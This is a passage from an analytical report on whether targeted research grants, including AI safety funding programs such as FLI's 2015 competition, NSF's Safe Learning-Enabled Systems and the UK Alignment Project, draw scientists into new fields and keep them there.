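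NIAID, the institute that managed much of the money, disagreed. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) argues that without biodefense, NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 and comparably less in later years. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, made the same point to reporters. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, he added that if NIH had refused the money, other departments would have spent it for similar purposes without NIH's scientists and review process. He also expected much of the research to help against other threats, such as pandemic influenza.

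Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* reports that the signatories said NIH grants for research on bacteria and yeast had dropped sharply since 2000, while NIAID claimed the opposite. The dispute extended into NIH. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 of the agency's own scientists joined the critics and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

The biodefense money could have been new, as Fauci said, even if the signatories were right that their subjects had shrunk. Researchers may have left those subjects voluntarily because biodefense was better funded. Or they may have kept applying to study ordinary bacteria and been rejected more often, while others won the biodefense grants. Some may also have relabeled their work. Both sides counted grants, and the letter's biodefense count included grants that merely referred to germs such as anthrax and plague.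 A biologist who had always studied how bacterial toxins enter cells could therefore add the anthrax toxin to her next proposal and appear to have switched to biodefense. Finding out who changed fields would require tracking individual scientists.

The signatories are some evidence about who stayed. They were reviewers and recipients of NIH grants, and many presumably still worked on the subjects they were defending, which also gave them a reason to see the decline in the worst light. The case doesn't show whether biodefense researchers would stay without the funding, because the funding was still in place in 2005. It does suggest a risk that a funder could easily overlook. If a program is large enough to draw most researchers away from neighboring topics, those topics may lose students and teachers too, and researchers who later want to return will find fewer of both.

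### Scientists who moved to COVID-19

In 2020 a very large number of scientists switched to Covid-19 work within weeks, before an ordinary grant competition could have funded them. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* reports that they came from virtually every field, including economics, education and engineering. Some had no background in medicine. In *The Researchers Who Pivoted to COVID-19*, Williams revisited several of them a year later, including a team at the University of Antioquia in Colombia that had designed ventilators.

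Urgency clearly drew in people whom a targeted call might never have reached, but it is less certain whether it kept them. The answer can depend on whether an evaluator follows the researcher or the laboratory, as one scientist's career shows. Sreejith Rajasekharan told the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, which run conferences for young scientists, that he had worked on flaviviruses, which include dengue and Zika. When the pandemic reached Italy, he switched to the new coronavirus and joined a group that characterized its genome there. Within about a year he had moved from Trieste to an institute in Hamburg and gone back to flaviviruses, while his former laboratory continued the coronavirus work with updated goals.

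This is a single case, and it involves a change of employer as well as topic. Junior scientists generally work on whatever their laboratory studies. Established researchers have more choice, but they also have more invested in their old subject.

The pandemic disrupted both scientists who moved to COVID-19 research and similar scientists who did not, which makes it hard to measure persistence by comparing them. Northwestern Engineering's *Pandemic's Effect on Scientists May Be Long Lasting, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study in which scientists who did no COVID-19 research started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, even though their output of papers had mostly recovered. If those missing projects led to fewer papers later, scientists who moved would look more productive by comparison even if they had gained nothing. The decline shouldn't count as a harm of redirection either,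 because closed laboratories and lost contact with colleagues could have caused much of it.

Emergency funding for COVID-19 and public concern about the disease probably declined together, so even a complete list of who left the field would not show which decline mattered more. An evaluator would have to compare scientists who were equally interested in the virus but had different luck with later grants, much as Myers did for NIH.

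### What could make a change last

Continued funding has the most evidence behind it for sustaining a shift in research. In Myers's data the shift faded around when a typical grant expired, and Alzheimer's research attracted newcomers while its budget was growing quickly. A study of interrupted funding, summarized by the Good Science Project, a US group that studies science policy, also supports this. It compared laboratories that had to wait at least 30 days between NIH grants with similar laboratories whose funding continued. Among people who worked in a laboratory with a single standard NIH grant, an interruption lowered relative earnings by 20%, and those who left universities were not simply moving to better-paid jobs in industry. In laboratories with more than one grant, an interruption had no measurable effect on employment.

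A research group with several grants can keep its students and staff when one grant ends, but it may not be able to continue the research that grant funded. If a professor's other grants are for image classifiers, she can keep paying a student whose safety grant has ended, but she will have to ask the student to work on image classifiers. The safety research is more likely to continue if at least one of the other funders also supports it.

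Sometimes a public agency starts funding a subject that a private foundation funded first. The Rosalinde and Arthur Gilbert Foundation and the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR) had supported new investigators in Alzheimer's research for about ten years when the National Institute on Aging (NIA) started a small-grant program for the next generation of researchers in the field in 2018. AFAR's *Small Research Grant Program for the Next Generation of Researchers* describes both programs. The sequence is encouraging, but the federal budget for dementia was already rising fast, and NIA might have started its program anyway.

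Researchers might also stay with a topic because they already have the expertise and equipment to study it, so they have less to learn when they apply for a second grant. This effect was apparently too weak to keep the grant winners Myers studied close to the topic of the call. It might be stronger for researchers who have moved their whole group to the new topic and let their old projects lapse, but few scientists seem to do this for a four-year grant.

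In theory, funding students is more promising than funding established researchers, because students have no earlier specialty to return to and their grant work may be their main qualification for the next job. The evidence is thin, however, and it has a selection problem, because students who join safety projects may have wanted to work on safety all along. Even students who want to stay may have to leave if there are no jobs or grants in the field.

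Recognition seems to help a field keep and attract researchers. Brian Uzzi and colleagues matched topics whose researchers had won a major scientific prize with similar topics that had no winner. The prize-winning topics retained 55% more scientists and attracted 37% more newcomers, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*. A prize may reassure scientists that working on a topic will help their careers, which a grant alone can't do. But prize committees try to pick important subjects, and they may notice signs of growth that the matching missed. NIH's genetics panel of 1958 is an older example of building a field with more than money, though its effect is just as hard to separate from the growth of genetics itself.

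A funder could instead offer longer grants, which delay the point when a researcher has to find other money, but these may change her plans less than the funder hopes. Myers and Tham (2023) found that researchers were very unwilling to give up grant money in return for more time, and that the design of a grant seems to affect who applies more than it affects how recipients use the grant. If so, many recipients of a ten-year AI safety grant may stay in the field mainly because the grant attracted people who already intended to stay.

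## What grant programs for AI safety have achieved so far

AI safety funders have run targeted calls since 2015, and their grants have gone to roboticists, statisticians, economists and at least one string theorist. It is much less clear whether the money drew these people to safety work. Nobody appears to have compared the winners of any AI safety program with rejected applicants, or with similar researchers who never applied, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden. The record mostly covers the terms funders offered and what some of the winners proposed to do. The most detailed public review is a funder's retrospective on a competition it had helped pay for.

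### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for proposals in the first half of 2015 and funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, mainly to help the field grow. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the projects' results after about a year and a half. Open Philanthropy staff sorted many of the projects into groups and, for some groups, guessed what would have happened without the grant competition.

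| Group of projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgment given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organizations in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
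| A rationality training center and its summer program | 2 | No judgment given |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members were worried about AI before 2015.)

Another eight projects received no separate judgment, assuming no project belongs to two groups. Open Philanthropy thought that nine projects probably depended on the competition and eight probably didn't, which leaves 20 unclear. The projects that depended on the competition could make up anywhere from about a quarter to more than three-quarters of the total.

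These are also rough judgments, largely from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy's staff. He had low confidence in them because he hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. He probably knew more about the plans of effective altruists than about those of professors he had met only through their proposals, so the leaders of some of the nine projects that seemed to depend on the money may have had plans he hadn't heard about.

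Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some proposals only nominally addressed safety, and that the researchers would continue other work they "would have carried out anyway". It didn't say how many of the 37 it had in mind, and it avoided naming projects to protect people's reputations.

The size of the grants might have made this more likely. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. That would hardly support a new line of research, but it could supplement a project that already had a student and a computer budget. FLI had lowered the average grant to fund more projects, which made some applicants unhappy. It also had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for recipients to plan hiring.

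Open Philanthropy also tried to estimate how many projects its money had made possible. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects ranked too low to receive money. By the end of their first year, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If all eight depended on Open Philanthropy, each cost it about $148,000. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. If it would have funded four that way, the cost per additional project doubles, although Open Philanthropy's money would then also have prevented those cuts.

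One reviewer may have mattered as much as some of the money. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined FLI's review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that those four would probably have failed without him. Which researchers a program brings in can therefore depend on who reviews the proposals.

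FLI reported that the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that winners had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. The papers amount to little more than one per project, and nobody knows how many of them the groups had already planned. Open Philanthropy also thought the call had prompted AI researchers in neighboring fields to consider what they might do on safety. This effect might have reached many more people than the 37 grants did, but Open Philanthropy was uncertain how large it was and had no way to measure it.

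The competition may have influenced other funders too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell persuaded NSF to include similar language in a call for proposals on robust AI. An NSF program director had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter on research priorities. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the competition itself played a role, but it concluded that academics such as Russell might influence government calls more than it had expected.

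### The National Science Foundation's program

In February 2023, NSF opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a program devoted to safety. It offered $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine learning components, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only US institutions could apply.

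The call had unusually strict rules about what counted as safety. NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. This rule addressed a problem close to the one Ren and colleagues later found in safety benchmarks. Applicants had to explain in plain English what they meant by safety, list the conditions under which their guarantees would hold and describe how they would test them. If a proposal left out a required section, NSF returned it without review.

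Rules like these make the crudest relabeling harder, because a group can't just add a paragraph about safety to a project whose real aim is higher accuracy. But they apply to the topic of the work, not to whether it would have happened without the grant. A laboratory that has spent ten years making robots reliable could meet every requirement with a paper it already planned to write.

NSF also excluded projects on securing systems against adversaries, some of which other funders count as safety research. The hypothetical robustness group described earlier could have proposed its paper on detecting images unlike any in the training data. It could not have proposed its paper on stickers that fool a road-sign classifier or its new work on language models, the only one of its papers that marked a change of direction.

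In the first round, NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each, several times what a typical FLI project received. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For example, a team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail. Princeton researchers proposed a system that monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe.

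Only two of the 11 descriptions focus on AI systems that generate text or other content. A Harvard group sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed ways to check and enforce constraints on what AI programs generate. The other nine descriptions have little obvious connection with misalignment, the main concern of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

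The University of Wisconsin–Madison's grant went to a researcher who already worked on the topic of the call. The project aims to detect data unlike what a system saw in training. Its leader, Sharon Li, had worked on this for years, and in 2018 she and two coauthors published a well-known method for detecting unfamiliar images. The grant may well have let her do more of this research, or do it on a larger scale, but it can't have introduced her to the subject. NSF might reasonably regard that as a success, since it wanted to create a community of researchers in the area, which needs experts as well as newcomers.

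NSF has since archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024. If the first three-year grants started in late 2023, they are only now ending, so it is too early to know whether any winners who changed direction will stay with their new topics.

### Calls that invited newcomers

OpenAI appealed more directly to people outside the field with its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, announced in December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The program offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI was "especially excited to bring new people into the field".

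Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The stipend was far more than a typical US department pays a research assistant, so a student could have chosen a safety topic even if her professor had no grant for it. The fellowship may have been the part of the program most likely to redirect someone, unless most applicants already wanted to work on safety.

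OpenAI promised a simple application for its Superalignment grants and a decision within four weeks of the closing date. A fast process makes applying easier, but it also favors people who already have a project in mind. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't easily check how many were new to the field. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team. Professors who had taken up the topic partly because a leading company backed it then had some reason to wonder how long that support would last.

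Open Philanthropy made a larger offer in 2025, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. (Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy.) The call was open to experts and to people who had "barely thought about" its research areas. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

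The application began with a statement of only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. A short statement removes much of the risk for a researcher unsure whether her ideas fit, and Open Philanthropy told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. But someone rejected after writing 300 words has probably learned little about the topic. If the rejected Swedish applicants shifted their research because they had spent weeks on a proposal, a call like this would have less effect on people rejected at the first stage.

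Open Philanthropy also offered to help new professors set up their laboratories, and would consider applicants who were still looking for a faculty job, including some who thought they might go into industry instead. New professors have to choose projects and recruit students anyway, so a grant at that point could affect a group's direction for years. They also have less existing work to give up than professors whose laboratories are already full. These terms show whom Open Philanthropy hoped to attract, but they don't show who came.

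Some other programs have made less effort to attract outsiders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the nonprofit considered only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it had little capacity to evaluate proposals. One grant went to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich to study several ways AI systems can fail, including model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by asking it questions. Tramèr had coauthored an influential paper on the subject in 2016. Nominators can only suggest people they have heard of, who will often have already worked on the problem.

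In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines began offering grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for customizing models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The program seems to aim mainly at speeding up research, since the company invites people whose safety projects the credits could accelerate. Credits can't pay a student, so they are most useful to a group that already has staff and a plan but lacks computing. Any additional work is therefore more likely to come from faster or larger experiments than from a change of topic.

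### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The organizers tried hard to reach researchers in other disciplines. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says that solving the alignment problem would require researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the research questions by discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own, so an economist could find a question suited to her skills without first learning how AI safety researchers divide up their field.

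Listing questions in researchers' own technical language addresses an obstacle that a bigger budget doesn't. Some of the scientists in Myers's data may have ignored funding calls far from their own research because they couldn't see how their work applied, and such a list might have helped them. It might also help researchers who merely relabel their existing work to get funding, since they would know exactly which phrases to use.

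UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. By then the budget had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 per project, although UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Grant recipients could also receive computing resources and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

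Many people applied for the money, and the number of institutions they came from suggests that interest extended well beyond a few specialist groups. These figures are not evidence that hundreds of researchers changed direction, because some applicants already worked on AI safety and others may have submitted a project they had offered to a different funder. AISI judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, which would not necessarily identify work that would not have happened without the grant.

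UK AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller program, offered up to £200,000 per project. UK AISI's *Grants* told applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition makes the funder's aim clear, but applicants have every reason to say they meet it, and AISI would find it hard to prove them wrong.

The two-stage process could have affected what even unsuccessful applicants studied. According to UK AISI's timetable for the first round, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to work on their full proposals with a "research sponsor", who helped them develop their plans, budgets and argument for how the work would reduce risk. For applicants from other fields, this was a short private introduction to alignment research. Forty-one of the 101 applicants had this help but received no grant, which makes them an obvious comparison group for the winners.

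AISI controls its grants more closely than NSF does. Its projects last between six months and two years, and it pays monthly in arrears, provided that grantees report on agreed milestones. A grantee would find it harder to hide a drift back to her old topic than under a typical NSF grant. But she would also have less freedom to follow an unexpected result, and two years is a short time to learn a new subject, hire somebody and publish.

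### Some winners and their earlier work

The Alignment Project's winners include researchers whose previous work had little to do with AI safety. AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they are probably not typical. One of the three is from LawZero, a nonprofit that the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. That project didn't require anyone to change fields. Bengio himself had moved into safety before the Alignment Project existed.

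The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT came from a much more distant field. They are leading theorists of mechanism design, which studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result, as in a well-run auction. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), they studied how to set such rules when the designer knows little about what the participants believe about one another. Their survey *Information Design* (2019) covers the related problem of choosing what participants know when the rules are fixed.

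Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are using their Alignment Project grant to apply the same tools to AI systems. They plan to model how a system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They also plan to study what they call memory design. A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which an employer can't make an employee do, and this might offer new ways to influence how the system behaves.

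The question seems to be new for them, though the methods aren't. A similarity score based on words would probably show a clear move, since their older papers contain little about AI memory. A score based on references might show much less, because the new papers will presumably cite the same economic theory. The case for redirection is fairly good, but Bergemann was already interested in AI. In February 2025, five months before the Alignment Project opened, he and two colleagues released a paper on how companies should price access to large language models. That paper is about markets, not safety, so the call may have turned an existing interest in AI toward alignment, though he might also have moved to alignment without it.

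Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are a more difficult case. Silverstein is known for work on string theory and cosmology, while Ganguli uses ideas from physics to study brains and neural networks. Their project concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimizer behaves a little like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will stop in. Silverstein and Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative without friction, called Energy Conserving Descent. The ball keeps moving but slows down where the error is lowest, and the theory predicts how likely it is to end up in each region.

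De Luca and Silverstein introduced the method in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022) as a general way to solve optimization problems. That was three years before the Alignment Project began, so Silverstein had moved from physics into machine learning without this grant. Under the grant, she and Ganguli will test the optimizer at a larger scale and examine whether changing the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A group promoting a new optimizer would do all of this anyway. NSF's program might have rejected that part of the project, since better performance was not a safety goal under its rules.

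The rest of the project is more specific to alignment. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether a predictable optimizer lets developers steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and toward more complex, aligned ones. This experiment may not have been planned without a safety funder, because it has no obvious purpose outside safety. The grant seems to cover both a continuation of earlier work and something new. An evaluator would need to know how much of the money and time went to each part, which isn't clear from the proposal's title and abstract.

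Benjamin Van Roy, also at Stanford, needed less redirection toward safety work. He has studied reinforcement learning since the 1990s, and by 2023 he was working on how companies train chatbots from people's ratings. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), which he wrote with several colleagues, shows that common methods can reward answers that conflict with what people prefer. This work was already close to alignment research, whether or not it was described that way.

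Van Roy is involved in two of the 60 projects. One is about what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. John Duchi, a statistician and engineer, leads it, and Ramesh Johari is the third member. For Van Roy, this project looks like a natural next step from the 2023 paper. His other project is a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond the flaws of particular training methods, so the grant might have encouraged him to take on a bigger question. Selection still seems the best explanation for his presence in the program.

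The same program gave grants to two Canadian researchers who are applying statistics to alignment, both fellows at the Alberta research institute Amii (Amii, 2026). Bei Jiang will study failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them, using statistical tools that other fields have developed for rare events but that AI researchers seldom use. Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical method of retraining models while they are in use can correct bad behavior that emerges over time. Each receives $165,000 for a year, with the option of a second year.

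Statisticians can probably move to such topics more cheaply than Myers's biomedical scientists could, because they can keep using their methods and don't need a new laboratory. Jiang and Kong also already held research chairs in AI. The government announced the awards in February 2026, so the winners have had little time to publish. For now, their earlier papers can be compared only with the plans for their funded projects.

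### The second round that did not open

As of early December 2026, the Alignment Project did not appear to have opened a second round. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February that one was due in the summer, and UK AISI still expected this in March. By August, UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

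The change came at an awkward time for newcomers. The shortest projects lasted only six months, and the longest will finish by about early 2028. Without it, an economist who wanted to continue could have applied to reviewers who already knew her work and didn't expect a long record in AI safety. She may now have to persuade a funder that doesn't know her work. Researchers who missed the first round but started preparing for the second might also return to their usual subjects.

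AISI gave no reason on the program's web page. This is a guess, but losing some of the people who ran the first round may have made a second one harder to organize. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team left to help found Resolution, a research nonprofit.

Resolution offers an alternative to a grant program by employing researchers directly. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it roughly four times what the Alignment Project awarded in total. Resolution expects to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Daniel Murfet, one of its founders, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on alignment. A professor who does that can't return to her old topic when a grant runs out, as the scientists in Myers's study seem to have done. But few people are willing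 to give up tenure, and Resolution intends to hire mainly experienced researchers. It acknowledges that this may worsen a shortage of people able to start other alignment groups and leave fewer opportunities for researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

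## How far evidence from other fields applies to machine learning

Without controlled studies of AI safety grants, a funder has to rely mostly on results from medicine, energy and engineering. The argument that those results carry over to machine learning has three premises:

1. Changing topic costs a machine learning researcher about as much as it costs other scientists.
2. What she mainly lacks for safety work is something a grant can pay for.
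3. Apart from the money and the cost of moving, she is indifferent between safety and other topics.

If all three were true, a targeted call on AI safety should redirect researchers about as well as a similar call in another field. Each is at least partly doubtful, and some of the doubts suggest a safety call would do better than that, while others suggest it would do worse. The Swedish calls are probably the closest precedent, because several covered computing topics, but the last of them was in 2018, when few machine learning groups worked on large language models.

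### Switching costs

Myers finds it unsurprising that redirecting biomedical scientists is expensive, because their training is so specialized. Machine learning researchers specialize too, but they share more of their tools. A group that moves from image classifiers to language models can keep its processors and much of its software, and can download many models and test questions for free.

Safety experiments also tend to be easy to set up. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Silva considers this a weakness because these metrics can miss harm to people, especially Black communities. But it means newcomers rarely have to recruit participants, whereas many of the targeted applications in Myers's data involved human subjects.

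Topics within safety also change quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online analysis of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, found that adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on dangerous capabilities and on deception by models grew from almost nothing. The analysis did not track individual researchers, so newcomers may have written many of the papers on the newer topics.

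After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many research groups took up large language models without a targeted call for proposals. This suggests that switching was easy, but the groups also had a lot to gain, including attention, new problems and better job prospects for their students. Scientists also rushed into COVID-19 research, even though they usually find it hard to change topics. A large enough reward can persuade researchers to make a difficult switch, so a rush into a topic doesn't show that switching was easy.

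How hard it is to switch to safety work also depends on which part of the field a researcher enters. Someone who has spent years looking for changes to an image that fool a classifier can apply much of what she knows to attacks on language models, but she would have more to learn before writing about why a system might seek power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A researcher can learn the idea in an afternoon, but she would need longer to find a research question about it that reviewers will respect.

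Safety work also used to put a researcher's reputation at risk. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, the field became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much. A professor who wrote about machines escaping human control risked looking unserious. In the essay's account, academics are still a bit more cautious than others, but AI can already do so much that the subject no longer requires much speculation. The risk to reputation has therefore probably fallen since FLI's competition in 2015.

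AI agents may have made it even easier to change research topics. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on systems that improve themselves, describes how people wrote all the code before 2023, then worked with chatbots and coding agents, and now use agents that delegate work to other agents. More than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believe they could be close to fully automating AI research. If an agent can reproduce an earlier result, write the code for a first experiment and summarize an unfamiliar literature, a newcomer should need less time to get started. This is an inference from what agents can do, and confirming it would require a study of researchers who changed topics.

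AI agents might have only a small effect on safety research, for two reasons. They improve most reliably on work that can be checked, such as code that has to pass a test, so they may help more with attacking a model than with deciding what should count as deception. They also make it easier for researchers to stay productive on an old topic or switch to a new one outside safety.

If researchers can switch fields more easily, grants should attract more of them, but more are also likely to switch without a grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call for proposals reaches 100 groups. If switching is hard, two groups would take up safety work anyway and 12 would do so with the grant on offer, so the grant redirects 10. If switching is easy, 40 would take it up anyway and 55 with the grant on offer, so the grant redirects 15. However, the funder can't tell those 15 from the other 40, and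 if it funds all 55, it pays for almost four groups for each one it redirects. Researchers who can switch to safety easily can also leave again when the money ends.

### Pay, computing and access to models

A grant pays for research, but a professor may want things it doesn't cover, most obviously a higher income. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than universities do, and a grant can add only a little to a professor's salary. Doubling a safety grant's research budget would do little to keep someone who is leaving for higher pay.

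High industry pay doesn't explain why a professor who stays at her university would avoid safety research. It may matter more to her students, who can compare a research assistant's stipend with a company's offer. Even with a large grant, she may struggle to find anyone to do the work, and the grant would then fund less new research than the same sum would in a field with fewer outside jobs.

A researcher who leaves a university for a company may still work on safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 20% of the companies' papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of the universities' (438 of 3,140) as "safety and reliability". The companies' safety work was concentrated in alignment and testing. A grant that persuades a professor to turn down a job on a company's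 safety team might not increase the amount of safety research, though it could change who chooses the questions and who can see the results.

Grants can, in principle, pay for computing, so a shortage of computing is a reason to expect them to work. But OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for independent researchers. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars that also has to pay students is too small for a university group to train anything close to a frontier model.

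Access to the most capable models is even harder to buy. A company may sell answers from its best model without letting outsiders examine the model's internal computations or change its training. A professor who wants to do interpretability research on such a model needs the company's permission, however large her grant. She can instead use models that anyone may download, which are good enough for many questions. OpenAI also acknowledges that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research, and it says outsiders can explore conceptual and theoretical work, among other things. The economists and statisticians in the Alignment Project need relatively little computing, so money for salaries may come closer to meeting their needs.

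Surveys provide only indirect evidence of what holds researchers back. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 0.6% mentioned the cost of research or computing, and 0.9% mentioned the state of AI research itself, for example that the most advanced work had moved out of universities. The question was about AI's dangers, so these low figures don't mean that most groups have enough computing. When asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Some of these researchers might welcome a government or foundation grant partly because it didn't come from a company.

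If a shortage of money is a smaller obstacle in machine learning than in medicine, budgets should influence researchers less than Myers's estimates imply. Easier switching between research topics would have the opposite effect, and the available evidence doesn't show which of the two effects is larger.

### What researchers think of safety work

Myers's price applies to scientists who judge a new topic only by its cost and reward. Machine learning researchers also have views on safety itself, which several surveys have covered.

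The most favorable results come from a 2023 survey of people who had published at major AI conferences (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Of the 1,329 who answered a question about safety research, 70% thought society should prioritize it more, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may carry out a request literally and miss what the person wanted. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

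That last answer is the most relevant to a funder. A researcher can believe that society should do more safety research and still prefer that somebody else do it, especially if she expects the problem to be hard and thinks her own subject is just as useful. A grant could persuade her more easily than it could persuade someone who thinks the whole subject is a mistake, but she would still need a reason to move.

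O'Donovan and colleagues' survey seems much less favorable. They received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 from researchers who had published AI papers, more than three-quarters of them at universities or research organizations. Among the 3,718 who wrote what worried them most, 3.4% named existential risk (the danger that advanced AI could cause irreversible catastrophe) and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) were the most common answers.

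The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so even the most common worry accounted for only about a tenth of them. Someone who worries most about misinformation may also want more safety research. Under the broader definitions, safety also includes malicious use and systems that nobody can explain. Karanam, who read and coded most of the responses, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

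Both surveys have weaknesses. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Critics object that asking for the probability of human extinction, as Grace and colleagues do, steers people toward catastrophic answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of the framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The objection applies less to the question about priorities, which doesn't mention extinction.

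AI researchers' opinions on the pace of AI progress have probably shifted since 2023. In Grace and colleagues' survey that year, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic than the current speed or a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

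If many researchers are sympathetic, a safety funder might not have to pay as much as NIH would for an equally distant topic. But most sympathetic researchers have not moved to safety work, even after years. According to the academic essay on self-improvement, some researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task fairly soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". They might be the best candidates for redirection, because they already accept the reason for the work and something else is keeping them from it. Those who care most, however, may already have moved or be about to, in which case a grant would support them without changing their direction.

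Some researchers would also be very expensive to attract, even if the average researcher would not. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 10% of those who disagreed, compared with 2% of those who thought it inevitable. A researcher who thinks the danger is mostly hype might refuse a grant of any realistic size to study misalignment, but be glad to work on fraud or unreliable medical software.

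### Myers's price and actual grants

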